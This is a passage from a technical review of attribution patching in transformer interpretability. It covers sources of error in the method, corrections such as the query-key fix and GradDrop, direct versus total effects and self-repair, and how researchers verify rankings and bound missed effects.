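Keys take more work than queries, because every later position may attend to a given key. The researcher has to find the change in attention weights for the query at each of those positions, then sum the estimates. Doing this naively takes operations proportional to the cube of the prompt length. Kramár and colleagues reduce this to the square by using the fact that patching one key changes only one score for each query. The weight on that key follows the same S-shaped curve as in the two-key case, and all the other weights shrink or grow by the same factor. If the patched key's weight rises from 0.2 to 0.6, every other weight halves. The full correction,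 for all queries and keys, takes less compute than two forward passes.

On the Barcelona prompt, the fix accounted for most of the improvement in the ranking of attention components. It does not help with value vectors, the vectors that a head averages using its weights, but they don't need it because the head's output is already linear in them. Edges that end in a neuron have a similar problem, since a neuron's activation function also has flat regions. For these edges, Kramár and colleagues propose estimating the change in the neuron's input, applying the activation function exactly, and linearising only the rest.

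The fix doesn't correct the errors from later layers. It also doesn't account for the unexplained finding that denoising gave worse rankings than noising, because the method tested already included the fix.

### A metric at its minimum

Saturation hides the effects of particular components, but a badly chosen metric can hide the effects of all of them. KL divergence is at its minimum on the unpatched run, so its gradient there is zero. Attribution patching therefore estimates every effect as zero, since each exact effect consists entirely of the higher-order terms it drops.

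Suppose the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 and the only other answer a probability of 0.1. Patching one head lowers the right answer's probability to 0.6, and patching another lowers it to 0.85. The KL divergences are 0.226 and 0.011, so the first head's effect is about twenty times larger. The linear estimate is zero for both heads. Sorting the heads by these estimates would give an order that depends on rounding errors or on how the software breaks ties. Rescaling the estimates would not help, because they would still be zero.

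The same happens with any smooth measure of distance from the unpatched output, such as the squared change in a logit. Exact patching is unaffected, so ACDC can use KL divergence. Syed and colleagues switched their gradient method to task-specific metrics such as the logit difference, which generally has a nonzero slope at the clean run. Taking the gradient on the corrupted run, as in denoising, also avoids the minimum, as long as the metric still measures distance from the clean output.

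### Curvature in the component and in the rest of the network

The query-key fix deals with a nonlinearity right next to the patched component, but Zhang and Wang argue that most of the error arises later, in the network's response to the patch. Their main evidence comes from neurons, each of which receives a number $z$ and outputs $f(z)$, where $f$ is a fixed, curved activation function. They reason that if this curve caused the error, its second derivative $f''(z)$ should predict the curvature of the metric with respect to $z$. In three model families, the network's curvature was 2 to 66 times the neuron's own, and the correlation between them was 0.04. Correcting the estimates with $f''(z)$ left errors above 750%, worse than no correction.

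The result rules out $f''(z)$ as a correction, but it doesn't establish where the error comes from. Let $G$ be the metric as a function of the neuron's output. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{d^2M}{dz^2} = G'(f(z))\, f''(z) + G''(f(z))\, f'(z)^2 .$$

The first term is the neuron's own curvature multiplied by $G'$, the slope of everything downstream, and the second comes from curvature downstream. Zhang and Wang compared the total with $f''(z)$ alone, leaving out $G'$. Because $G'$ varies in size and sign between neurons, the correlation could be close to zero even if the rest of the network were linear. A ratio of 66 could come from either a steep slope or curvature downstream.

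Their error measurements are better evidence, and for neurons they support the opposite conclusion. Kramár and colleagues note that the exact effect is the same whether a researcher replaces a neuron's value before or after the activation function. The estimate differs, because replacing the value after the function removes the need to approximate $f$. In Pythia-2.8B, the median error was 35.4% before the function and 6.2% after it, with the same number of measurements for each. Most of the error before the function must therefore come from approximating the neuron's own activation function, and a researcher can avoid it by patching after the function instead.

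For the output of an attention head or the residual stream, the claim about the downstream network holds almost by definition, because the patched value does not pass through a nonlinearity of its own. If later layers add curvature, errors should be less predictable for components near the start of the model. GPT-2 Small fits this pattern, with the median estimate of $L_i$ falling from 0.065 in the first layer to 0.0001 in the last, but Gemma-2-2B shows no such decline.

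The query-key fix recomputes the softmax over the whole patch and needs no second derivative, although Zhang and Wang class it among the corrections that use only local curvature. Their version of the improved method reduced the median error for heads in Pythia-410M from 4.4% to 2.9%, but they measured heads at their outputs, after the softmax, and did not test the queries and keys for which the fix was designed.

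### A score for unreliable estimates

A researcher can calculate the quadratic term without any interventions, by multiplying the gradient by $\delta_i$ and differentiating the result once more. Zhang and Wang use it for a reliability score (it can also serve to correct the estimate):

$$\tilde{R}_i = \frac{|\delta_i^{\top} H_i\, \delta_i|}{2\,|\hat{\Delta}_i|} .$$

This score is the size of $q_i$ without the remainder. Despite its name, a high score means the estimate is unreliable. In the neuron example, the score is 0.25 when the second derivative is 0.2. When the second derivative is 1.0, the score is 1.25 and the estimate has the wrong sign. At a score near 1, the omitted term is about as large as the estimate, so the exact effect could be about twice the estimate or close to zero, depending on the term's sign.

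On 3,600 estimates for heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, the score had a Spearman correlation of 0.48 with the true relative error. Its AUC (area under the curve) for detecting bad estimates, meaning those with errors above 50%, was 0.70. This is the chance that a randomly chosen bad estimate scores higher than a randomly chosen good one, so guessing would give 0.5. A threshold of 0.3 flags 40% of the estimates, including 89% of the bad ones (the recall), but only 36% of the flagged estimates are bad (the precision).

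Those figures imply that about 16% of all the estimates were bad, compared with 3% of those below the threshold. An estimate with a low score is therefore unlikely to be bad, and a high score is mainly a reason to measure the exact effect.

The reported AUC of 0.70 doesn't quite fit the other figures, because knowing only whether each score was above or below 0.3 would give an AUC of about 0.79. Either the score orders estimates badly on each side of the threshold, or the figures come from different samples. In another analysis of Pythia-410M, the same threshold flagged only 7% of components.

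Zhang and Wang also divide the components into quarters by the size of the patch or of the exact effect, and report AUCs above 0.97 in the upper three quarters for every model they evaluated. The overall AUC can still be 0.70 because, for some components in the lowest quarter, the score divides one tiny number by another, and an error too small to matter can exceed 50% of the effect. If most of the large relative errors are in that quarter, they dominate the overall AUC. The overall AUC also compares scores between quarters, and the same score may mean different things in different quarters.

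Performance on larger effects matters more to someone looking for important components. But a researcher with only estimates cannot tell which components have larger effects. A small estimate may belong to a component that hardly matters, or to an important one that attribution patching has underestimated. The size of the patch is easier to use because the two forward passes already provide it.

The softmax example shows that the score can miss a large error. If the rest of the network is linear, moving the gap from 6 to 0 gives a score of about 3. The researcher would flag the estimate, although the score understates the true error, which is 33 times the estimate. Moving the gap from 0 to 6 gives a score of exactly zero, even though the estimate is three times too large. The curve is steepest at a gap of 0 and has no curvature there, so the quadratic term is zero and the whole error is in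 the remainder.

A head in GPT-2 Small shows the milder form of this. Its exact effect of 0.765 is the seventh largest, but its estimate of 0.174 ranks 27th. Its score of 1.32 is far above the threshold, but the error is 3.4 times the estimate, so more than half of the error lies in the remainder.

### Why whole layers fare worse than heads

Kramár and colleagues expected smaller components to give better estimates, because the metric is closer to linear in them, but they did not test whole layers. The median relative errors that Zhang and Wang measured support the expectation:

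| Component | Pythia-410M | GPT-2 Small | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention head output | 4.1% | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| Whole MLP layer output | – | – | 45.6% |
| Residual stream | 45.4% | 42.1% | – |

If no error exceeded 5%, two estimates would be in the right order whenever they differed by more than 11%. With errors of up to 45%, they would have to differ by a factor of 2.6 to guarantee the right order. The figures are medians, so half of the errors are larger.

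Part of the reason is that the quadratic term grows faster than the estimate. A layer's output contains the contributions of many neurons, and the estimate for the whole is simply the sum of the estimates for the parts. The quadratic term also includes an interaction for every pair of parts:

$$\delta^{\top} H \delta = \sum_i \delta_i^{\top} H_{ii}\, \delta_i + \sum_{i \neq j} \delta_i^{\top} H_{ij}\, \delta_j ,$$

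where $H_{ij}$ describes how changing part $j$ alters the slope for part $i$. With $n$ parts there are $n$ terms of the first kind and $n(n-1)$ of the second. If the parts have similar effects and their interactions mostly have the same sign, the estimate grows in proportion to $n$ and the quadratic term in proportion to $n^2$. Interactions of opposite sign would cancel and slow this growth.

Layer normalisation adds to the error because it rescales the residual stream to a standard length before each block. Kramár and colleagues analyse a toy model that only divides a vector by its length. Suppose the clean and corrupted vectors are equally long but at right angles. The patch removes everything in the clean direction, yet the linear estimate for that direction is zero, because making the clean vector slightly longer or shorter has no effect after rescaling and the gradient is therefore zero.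 A single head usually changes the direction of the stream very little, so its estimate is much less distorted.

One proposed remedy is to hold the length fixed at its clean value when computing the gradient. In the toy model, this makes the estimate exact if both vectors have the same length. It also improves the estimate in nearly all cases where the angle between the vectors is more than 60 degrees, but mostly worsens it when the vectors are close together, as they are for small components. Kramár and colleagues did not try it on a real model.

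A component's size only partly predicts how accurate its estimate is. For single neurons in Pythia-410M, the median error is 4.3% if the researcher patches them after the activation function but 35.2% if the researcher patches them before it, which is not much better than the error for the entire residual stream. Estimates for large components can also be accurate. In the robot model GR00T N1.7, estimates for whole attention blocks correlated at 0.946 with the exact effects.

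## Total effects and direct effects

A component can affect the output directly, by contributing to the final prediction, and indirectly, by influencing later components. Activation patching recomputes every later layer after the patch, so the exact effect combines both. A linear estimate of this total effect can be badly wrong if the direct and indirect effects almost cancel, and even an accurate estimate can mislead a researcher who wanted to know about only one of them.

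### Three effects of one patch

The distinction comes from causal mediation analysis, which Kramár and colleagues trace to Robins and Greenland (1992) and Pearl (2001). McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, apply it to transformers. Write $a$ for a component's clean activation, $a'$ for its corrupted one, and $m(a)$ for the outputs of all later components when this component has the value $a$. The metric $M$ depends on both, and a patch has three effects:

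$$\text{total} = M(a', m(a')) - M(a, m(a))$$

$$\text{direct} = M(a', m(a)) - M(a, m(a))$$

$$\text{indirect} = M(a, m(a')) - M(a, m(a))$$

The total effect is the exact effect used so far. To measure the direct effect, a researcher patches the component but holds all later components at their clean outputs. To measure the indirect effect, the researcher records the later components' outputs in the patched run, then inserts them into a run where the component keeps its clean output.

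In the bar example, a head that detects the second "Michael" works at that word, but the model makes its prediction at the final "to". Only attention can move information between positions, so this head's direct effect is zero and its whole effect is indirect. A name mover works at the final word and writes "Jessica" straight to the output, so it has a direct effect.

Direct and indirect effects don't have to add up to the total effect, because the result of changing one part may depend on the other. In a transformer they nearly do. All components add their outputs to the residual stream, and the logits are a linear function of the sum once the scale of the final normalisation is fixed. For a logit difference, the direct effect of a component at the final position is then

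$$\Delta_i^{\text{direct}} = \frac{w \cdot (a_i' - a_i)}{\sigma},$$

where $w$ is the direction in the residual stream that raises the right answer's logit relative to the wrong one's, and $\sigma$ is the scale on the clean run. Two forward passes supply everything in the formula, for every component at once. Researchers often use a version with only the clean activation, called direct logit attribution, which measures what the component contributes rather than what a patch would change.

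Attribution patching needs a backward pass because it estimates the total effect. The gradient at a component is a sum over all the paths from it to the output, one of which runs straight there while the others pass through later layers. The straight path has no curvature except in the final normalisation, so for a logit difference nearly all of the error must come from the indirect part. (Edge attribution patching scores the straight path separately, as the edge from the component to the output.)

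A small score can therefore mean that the estimate of the total effect is wrong, or that the total effect is small even though the direct effect is large. Verification can correct a wrong estimate, but it can't reveal a large direct effect because it measures the total effect again.

### When the parts almost cancel

Suppose a component has a direct effect of +1.00 and an indirect effect of −0.90, because later layers undo most of what it does. The total effect is 0.10. If attribution patching gets the direct part right and overstates the indirect part by 10%, it estimates −0.99 for the indirect part and 0.01 for the total. A modest error in one part has made the total ten times too small. The damage depends on how nearly the parts cancel:

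| Indirect effect | Total effect | Estimate with a 10% larger indirect part | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0% |
| −0.50 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 10% |
| −0.70 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 23% |
| −0.90 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 90% |
| −0.95 | 0.05 | −0.045 | 190% |

The relative error in the total effect equals the relative error in the indirect effect multiplied by the ratio of the indirect effect's size to the total effect's size. In the last row, the estimate also has the wrong sign.

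This failure can occur even when every slope is reasonably accurate, unlike saturation, where the slope at one component poorly predicts the effect of the full patch. Understating the indirect part as −0.81 instead of −0.90 would also do harm, since the estimate would be 0.19, almost double the true total. Verification would catch that error, but it may never reach a component with an estimate of 0.01.

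### GradDrop

Kramár and colleagues designed a correction called GradDrop for such cases. It breaks up the cancellation by removing one layer at a time from the gradient calculation:

1. Run the clean and corrupted prompts as usual and store the activations.
2. Run the backward pass on the clean run, but set the gradient through one layer's output to zero. This has the same effect as holding that layer at its clean output, so paths through it no longer count.
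3. Estimate every component's effect with the altered gradients.
4. Repeat for each of the model's $L$ layers.
5. For each component, add up the absolute values of the $L$ estimates and divide by $L-1$.

The division is by $L-1$ because dropping a component's own layer removes all of its paths and gives an estimate of zero.

Suppose the model has ten layers and the indirect effect of the component with an estimate of 0.01 passes through a single later layer. Dropping that layer leaves only the direct effect, so the estimate is 1.00. Dropping the component's own layer gives 0, and dropping any of the other eight layers leaves 0.01. The GradDrop score is $(1.00 + 8 \times 0.01)/9 = 0.12$, twelve times the original estimate. A component with a direct effect of 0.10 and no indirect effect scores 0.10 with or without GradDrop. The two components now rank close together, as they should, because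 their total effects are equal.

But the near match between 0.12 and the true total of 0.10 is a coincidence. In a model with 36 layers, the same component would score $(1.00 + 34 \times 0.01)/35 = 0.04$. GradDrop can move a component up the ranking, but its score is an average over altered models and doesn't estimate the effect's size.

To check that cancellation caused the errors, Kramár and colleagues calculated the direct-effect ratio, the size of a component's direct effect divided by the size of its total effect. This ratio is 10 in the example. Among the neurons of Pythia-12B on the Barcelona prompt, the three worst misses that GradDrop corrected had ratios of 5.35, 12.2 and 0. The median ratio was 0 over all neurons, because most have no direct effect, and 0.77 over those that do.

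The two high ratios fit the explanation well. At a ratio of 12.2, the indirect effect must be at least 11.2 times the total, so overstating it by 9% is enough to bring the estimated total effect to zero. At 5.35, the error needed is at most 23%. Cancellation between direct and indirect effects can't explain the neuron with a ratio of 0, because it has no direct effect. Two indirect paths may have cancelled instead, and GradDrop can also break up that kind of cancellation. Still, this evidence comes from three neurons on one pair of prompts, and the neurons were chosen because the correction had helped them.

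GradDrop needs $L$ backward passes instead of one, or about half as many if the software reuses intermediate results. It also helps less when a researcher averages over many prompts, because near-cancellation tends to depend on the particular prompt pair, and a component missed on one pair usually shows up on others. Kramár and colleagues recommend GradDrop for single pairs but not for larger sets of prompts.

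### Later layers that compensate

Cancellation between direct and indirect effects is not rare, because later layers often counteract a patch. McGrath and colleagues found this in a 7-billion-parameter, 32-layer version of Chinchilla, using 1,209 prompts that call for factual knowledge, such as the sport that Honus Wagner played. For each case, they replaced one layer's attention or MLP output at the final position with its values from 15 other prompts. They then measured the total effect on the logit of the model's top answer and the changes in the direct effects of all the later layers.

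For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. The researchers had expected it to be at least as large, since removing a layer's output should both take away its own contribution and disrupt the layers that rely on it. In one example, replacing the output of attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more to the answer than before. They called this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. Late MLP layers, which normally push down the logit of the top answer, also compensated by pushing it down less when the attention layer promoting that answer was removed.

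In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, these responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. A layer with a direct effect of 1.00 then has a total effect of about 0.30, and attribution patching would be right to report 0.30. Compensation was also highly regular at layer 23, where a straight line relating it to the direct effect accounted for 92% of the variance. (The 92% measures how closely the points follow the line, while the 70% depends on the line's slope.)

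The regularity doesn't extend to individual heads, so dividing a head's total effect by 0.3 doesn't recover its direct effect. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) studied several model families by replacing single heads' outputs with values from unrelated text. The experiments used ordinary training text rather than a narrow task, with a million tokens for Pythia-1B. The paper defines self-repair as the change in the right answer's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head loses a direct effect of 0.5 but the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$.

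Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on average, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the compensation exceeded the head's original effect, so removing the head improved the prediction. For some heads with sizeable direct effects, such as one in layer 20 of Pythia-410M, direct effect and logit change had no clear relation. Ranking heads by direct effect would be a poor way to predict their ranking by logit change, and vice versa.

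Part of the compensation involves no later head or neuron. Removing a head usually shortens the residual stream, so the final normalisation divides it by a smaller factor, $S'$ instead of $S$, and everything that remains counts for more. With no other components downstream, the change in the logit is

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct} .$$

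If the logit is 15, the head's direct effect falls by 0.5 and $S/S'$ is 1.02, the logit changes by $0.30 - 0.51 = -0.21$. The 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda attribute possibly 30% of self-repair to normalisation. Matched prompts should reduce this share, because the inserted activation is more like the one it replaces.

### Is the compensation there before the patch?

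Whether attribution patching reports the total effect of a compensated component, or something closer to its direct effect, depends on how the compensation works. Consider a component whose activation $x$ falls from 1 to 0 when patched, with a direct effect of −1.0, and two ways for a later component to offset 70% of the loss:

- A counterweight always writes $-0.7x$. The metric is $0.3x$, so both the estimated and the exact effect are −0.3.
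- A backup writes nothing until $x$ drops below 0.5, then gradually adds up to 0.7. The exact effect is again −0.3, but the slope on the clean run is 1, because the backup is inactive there. The estimated effect is −1.0.

Attribution patching correctly finds a small total effect when there is a counterweight, but when there is a backup, it overestimates the total effect and happens to give the direct effect instead. Verification would then change the score from −1.0 to −0.3, so a researcher looking for the component that normally supplies the answer might discard it.

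Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that compensation generally comes from counterweights. They had four language models of about 7 to 9 billion parameters judge factual statements true or false. In each model they identified a core of one or two neurons that carried 53% to 57% of the effect on the verdict. They then moved the core's activation in steps from its clean value to its value on the opposite statement, and measured the contributions of other components at each step.

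Of 81 components downstream of the core, 68 had contributions that changed reliably with its activation. As the core's signal weakened, 52 of them opposed the verdict less or supported it more, as counterweights should, while the other 16 changed in the same direction as the core. These counts show that the components respond to the core, but not that the response is linear. The evidence for linearity is that the lines Ahmad and colleagues fitted predicted held-out intermediate steps with an R-squared of 0.65 to 0.91, depending on the model. In GPT-2 Small's name-completion circuit, seven of the ten testable heads also followed the pattern, all as counterweights.

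These results don't guarantee that a gradient on the clean run would capture the response. Each contribution compares a statement with its opposite, and the core's values on the two are always equally far from a midpoint, on opposite sides. Suppose a later component is inactive on one side of the midpoint and responds linearly on the other. At every step, one of the two statements is on the responsive side, so the component's contribution still plots as a straight line. But for statements that start on the inactive side, the slope on the clean run is zero, so attribution patching would miss the response. Ahmad and colleagues also studied mainly this one task, and they chose their candidate components by whether the weights promoted or suppressed words related to truth.

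Ahmad and colleagues also found that normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the responses they checked, whereas Rushing and Nanda's figure was possibly 30%. Much of the gap may be due to the interventions, since Ahmad and colleagues swapped activations between closely matched statements, which does not necessarily reduce the residual stream's norm.

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) suggests that more than one mechanism is involved. In Pythia-410M, a group of backup heads contributed more on average when certain retrieval heads (heads that look up information earlier in the text) were completely removed, but not when only the retrieval heads' direct input to selected later heads was removed. Heads that suppress an already predicted word did respond to the loss of that direct input. The backup heads therefore seem to depend on changes elsewhere in the network, which measuring one connection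 at a time would miss.

### A comparison in reward models

Direct and total effects can also disagree for reasons other than compensation. In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) compared the two kinds of measure in reward models, which score a language model's responses during training according to how much people would prefer them. A reward model projects the final residual stream onto a fixed reward direction to produce a single number. Nadaf projected the output of each attention and MLP layer onto this direction, which is the counterpart of direct logit attribution. He then patched each layer's output between a preferred and a less preferred response, and ranked the 64 components (32 attention and 32 MLP layers) by the absolute value of each measure.

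| Kind of prompt | Spearman correlation in Skywork | Spearman correlation in ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 (p = 0.0002) | −0.282 (p = 0.02) |
| Safety | −0.067 (p = 0.60) | +0.075 (p = 0.56) |
| Correctness | −0.255 (p = 0.04) | +0.125 (p = 0.33) |

Four of the six correlations are negative, and three of those have p-values below 0.05. (In the summary, Nadaf counts three negative and two significant.) Each correlation is computed over 64 components on a single pair of responses, so the p-values don't measure how the correlation would vary across other pairs. Only Skywork's result for helpfulness would remain significant after a standard correction for six tests. Nadaf acknowledges the single-pair limitation but considers the main conclusion, that projection doesn't predict patching effects, robust enough to report.

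These figures compare something close to a direct effect with a total effect, so some disagreement follows from the definitions. Neither method uses a gradient, so the figures don't measure the accuracy of attribution patching. On Skywork's helpfulness pair, the last three MLP layers had the largest projections, with 5.60 for the final one, while the largest patching effects were in the first two MLP layers and the first attention layer, led by 30.31 for the first MLP layer. McGrath and colleagues likewise found that early layers had large total effects and almost no direct effects, since nearly all their influence passes through later layers.

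The near-zero patching effects of the last MLP layers are harder to explain. Nadaf suggests that parallel paths compensate for them, but no layer comes after the final MLP, so only normalisation could compensate for that one. Another possible explanation is that patching sometimes misses the final token, which alone determines the reward. The two responses usually differ in length, and the software patches positions from the start only up to the length of the shorter one. If the preferred response is longer, its final token keeps its clean activation, so patching the final MLP layer would have no effect, however much the layer contributes.

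Swapping activations between different texts, position by position, is also a crude intervention. The effect of 30.31 is almost five times the average reward gap of 6.4 between preferred and less preferred responses on Skywork's helpfulness prompts. A patch with an effect that large probably disrupts how the model processes the text, rather than just transferring what makes one response better. The study supports Nadaf's advice not to treat a projection as a causal result, but its negative correlations may be partly due to his patching method.

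### Which effect should decide what is in a circuit?

One argument for using total effects is that direct effects miss important components that never write to the output. For example, the head that detects the repeated "Michael" has no direct effect, yet the name-completion circuit would not work without it. This is Kramár and colleagues' main objection to using direct effects to find important components. They add that measuring direct effects doesn't require attribution patching, since they are easy to compute for all components.

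McGrath and colleagues are more doubtful about total effects. They worry that a search based on them measures a damaged network, in which other parts have changed their behaviour, rather than the intact one. They suggest that more important components may be more robust to removal, which would make total effects most misleading for the components that matter most. Kramár and colleagues concede that, in the worst case, components hidden by compensation could be additional misses that their evaluation doesn't count.

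The strength of the objection to total effects depends on the mechanism. If a backup acts only after damage, the total effect understates what the component does in normal operation, and the component's direct effect is better evidence that it supplies the answer. If a counterweight is always active, it opposes the component in normal operation too. A component that adds 1.00 while a counterweight removes 0.70 in response contributes a net 0.30 even without patching, and the total effect describes that contribution accurately. Ahmad and colleagues' findings therefore weaken the objection, at least for the components they studied.

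Neither direct effects nor total effects are enough on their own to choose a circuit. A circuit chosen by direct effects would consist mostly of late components at the final position and omit the earlier components that determine their outputs. A circuit chosen by total effects may omit a component that supplies the answer if a backup can take over, though patching both together would reveal their shared role. Researchers can calculate direct effects from the activations they already store for attribution patching, so reporting both takes almost no extra computation. If a component has a large direct effect but a small exact total effect, that is a reason to look for later components that offset it before leaving it out of the circuit.

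## Components that the approximation misses

Verifying the top-ranked components corrects estimates that are too high, but a component whose estimate is far too low is ranked too far down the list to be measured. Kramár and colleagues therefore designed their corrections and evaluation around these false negatives, which have a large exact effect but a small estimate.

### Are false positives harmless?

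Their argument runs as follows:

1. Researchers want to find the few components with the largest effects.
2. Measuring the exact effects of a short list of high-ranked components is cheap.
3. These measurements expose the false positives, which have a large estimate and a small exact effect.
4. Finding every false negative would mean measuring all the other components, which is the expense that researchers use the estimate to avoid.

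On this view, a false positive wastes one measurement, while a false negative can make the account of the model wrong. The argument is sound for the workflow that Kramár and colleagues have in mind, but some of its premises are false for other workflows.

The effects may not be concentrated in a few components. Kramár and colleagues cite case studies in which sparse subgraphs drive complex behaviours, but also growing evidence that single neurons are not the meaningful units of a model and that directions across many neurons may be. Suppose a behaviour depends on a direction that runs evenly across 500 neurons, and patching the whole direction changes the metric by 1.0. If the neurons' effects add up, each neuron has an effect of 0.002. Even if the estimates ranked every neuron correctly, the top ten would account for only 2% of the total effect.

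The number of measurements that verification needs depends on whether the researcher wants to find the largest effects or get accurate sizes for a whole layer. Zhang and colleagues verified neurons in Gemma-2-9B, whose MLP layers have 14,336 neurons each, in order of estimated effect. Reducing the summed error to 1% of the summed effects took 32 measurements per layer for subject–verb agreement, 2,416 for name completion and 5,664 for factual completion. With roughly 256 measurements per layer, recall of the ten largest effects was nearly perfect on all three tasks, but the sizes for a whole layer were not yet accurate for name completion and factual completion.

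False positives can also cause misses when the number of measurements is fixed. If 90 overestimated components fill the top of the list and the researcher can make only 100 measurements, they will find at most ten important components, however accurate the estimates for those components are. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge this when they explain why a correction shouldn't inflate scores too freely.

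Without verification, the asymmetry between false positives and false negatives can disappear. The edge method of Syed and colleagues keeps the top $k$ edges without measuring their effects, so false positives remain. Each one takes the place of an edge that belongs in the top $k$, so the two kinds of error are equally common.

Missing components still matter somewhat more than surplus ones if the researcher lets the circuit grow. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) notes that researchers typically claim only that a circuit is sufficient for the behaviour, not that it is the smallest such circuit. Missing components can refute that claim, while surplus ones do it little harm.

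Testing for sufficiency doesn't always reveal missing components, however, because some components reduce the logit difference between the right and wrong answers. Suppose the full model's logit difference of 2.0 consists of +4.0 from the positive components and −2.0 from the negative ones. A circuit with half of the positive contributions and none of the negative ones also reaches 2.0. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that such a circuit seems to recover the model's full performance.

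### Measuring what a miss costs

Kramár and colleagues' main measure is the cost of verified recall, the number of forward passes needed to find and verify the top $K$ components. One badly misplaced component increases this number for many values of $K$. If the component with the seventh-largest effect is 27th on the estimated list, finding the top 7, 8, or 20 components takes at least 27 measurements.

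A relaxed version of the search stops once it has found 90% of the top $K$ components, so at $K=10$ it can leave one out. If this makes the search much shorter, the ranking is mostly good but places a few components far too low, whereas a search that is still long means the ranking is poor in general.

To compare methods with a single number, Kramár and colleagues average the costs over $K$. With $C_K$ for the cost at $K$, and $K$ itself as the cost for an oracle that knows the exact order, the summary is

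$$\text{relative cost} = \exp\left(\frac{\sum_K \frac{1}{K}\,\ln (C_K/K)}{\sum_K \frac{1}{K}}\right).$$

This is a geometric mean of the ratios $C_K/K$, with weights $1/K$. The weights for $K$ from 11 to 100 add up to about 2.3, as do those for $K$ from 101 to 1,000, so each order of magnitude counts about equally. The oracle has a relative cost of 1.

In the earlier six-component example, P has a relative cost of 1.00, Q of 1.02 and R of 1.16, not counting the passes used for the estimates. R's penalty for missing component 3 is small only because the list has just six components. If the third-largest component came last among 1,000 in an otherwise perfect ranking, the relative cost would be about 11.

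### Results on the Pythia models

Kramár and colleagues evaluated four Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They counted components separately at each token position and treated a head's query, key, value and output as four components.

| Prompts | Prompt pairs | Components |
|---|---|---|
| Michael and Jessica at the bar | 1 | Attention |
| The country Barcelona is in | 1 | Neurons |
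| Two unrelated text passages | 1 | Attention and neurons |
| Name completion with six names | 120 | Attention |
| Choosing "a" or "an" | 100 | Neurons |

They compared attribution patching with four ways of searching by exact interventions alone:

- The iterative method patches components one at a time in random order. With many prompt pairs, it first tries every component on a few pairs and then fully measures the most promising ones.
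- The block method shuffles the components into groups and patches each group as a whole. It then measures the members of the groups with the largest effects.
- The hierarchical method does the same with groups inside larger groups.
- Subsampling patches many random subsets and compares the results with and without each component.

Attribution patching found the most important components with less compute than any of these methods, and AtP\*, which adds the query-key fix and GradDrop, improved on it. The comparison probably favoured the alternatives, because the researchers chose settings such as the block size to minimise each method's relative compute. Attribution patching has no such settings.

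On the bar and Barcelona pairs in Pythia-12B, the curves for 90% recall showed that AtP\* still ranked a small minority of components too low. These misses therefore matter much less to a researcher who can tolerate losing one important component in ten than to one who needs them all.

The pair of unrelated passages was a harder test because the two prompts differ in nearly every way. Attribution patching was only somewhat less effective there, which Kramár and colleagues take as tentative evidence that the method doesn't depend on closely matched prompts. It also worked well on the two larger sets of prompts, particularly with the query-key fix.

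AtP\* can look worse on relative cost than attribution patching with the query-key fix alone, because GradDrop adds backward passes whether or not there is a miss to correct. Kramár and colleagues don't recommend GradDrop for larger sets of prompts. They suggest the query-key fix alone for attention components and plain attribution patching for neurons. They caution that these findings come from one model family and a handful of prompt sets, because measuring the exact effects takes so much compute.

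### A bound on the largest remaining effect

Measuring every component is the only way to be certain that nothing is missing, but a researcher can limit how large a missed effect could be without doing so. Kramár and colleagues use subsampling for this:

1. Rank the components by estimated effect and set aside the top $K$ for verification.
2. Draw a random subset of the others, including each with a small probability $p$, such as 1% or 3%. Patch the whole subset at once on a randomly chosen prompt pair and record the change in the metric.
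3. Repeat this many times with new subsets.
4. For each component, take the average change over the subsets that contain it and subtract the average over those that don't. Call the difference $D_i$ and its standard error $s_i$.
5. For each component, find the smallest effect size that the data rule out at the chosen confidence level.
6. Take the largest of these sizes as the bound for all the unverified components.

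With many samples, the bound at 99% confidence is roughly

$$\theta = \max_i \left( |D_i| + 2.33\, s_i \right).$$

Suppose the metric changes by 0.32 on average when a component is in the subset and by 0.30 when it isn't, with a standard error of 0.01 for the difference. The data then rule out an effect above about 0.043. Four times as many samples would halve the standard error and, if the difference stayed the same, lower the limit to about 0.032.

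The 99% guarantee holds for any number of components, because the overall bound is at least as high as the limit for the component with the largest true effect, and that limit is too low at most 1% of the time. But having more components makes the bound looser. Among a million components with no effect, the largest $|D_i|$ would be around five standard errors by chance, which would put the bound at about seven standard errors.

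The guarantee relies on an additivity assumption, namely that the effect of patching a set is approximately the sum of its members' individual effects. Kramár and colleagues work out what happens if pairs of components interact. Let $\sigma_{ij}$ be the amount by which the effect of patching $i$ and $j$ together exceeds the sum of their separate effects. Then the expected difference is

$$\mathbb{E}[D_i] = \Delta_i + p \sum_{j \neq i} \sigma_{ij} .$$

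If a component has an exact effect of 0.10 and its interactions add up to −2.0, the expected difference is 0.04 when $p$ is 3% and 0.08 when $p$ is 1%. More samples reduce the standard error but not this bias, so the bound could eventually fall below the true effect. A smaller $p$ reduces the bias, but each component appears in fewer subsets, so the researcher needs more samples. The test also assumes that the measured changes are roughly normally distributed, which tended to hold when Kramár and colleagues checked.

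The researchers calculated upper bounds on the effect sizes of components outside the top 1,024 by AtP\* estimate, at confidence levels of 90%, 99% and 99.9%. On a single prompt pair, a fairly large effect remained outside the top 1,024, and the bound fell to the size of that effect reasonably early in sampling. On a larger set of prompts, no large effect remained, and the bound kept falling with more samples.

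The bound is most useful for large sets of prompts. For example, verifying 1,024 components on each of the 120 name-completion pairs would take 122,880 forward passes, while subsampling spreads its measurements over the pairs and needs far fewer. The calculation also shows which component keeps the bound high, and that component is the natural one to measure next.

### A head that fell from 7th to 27th

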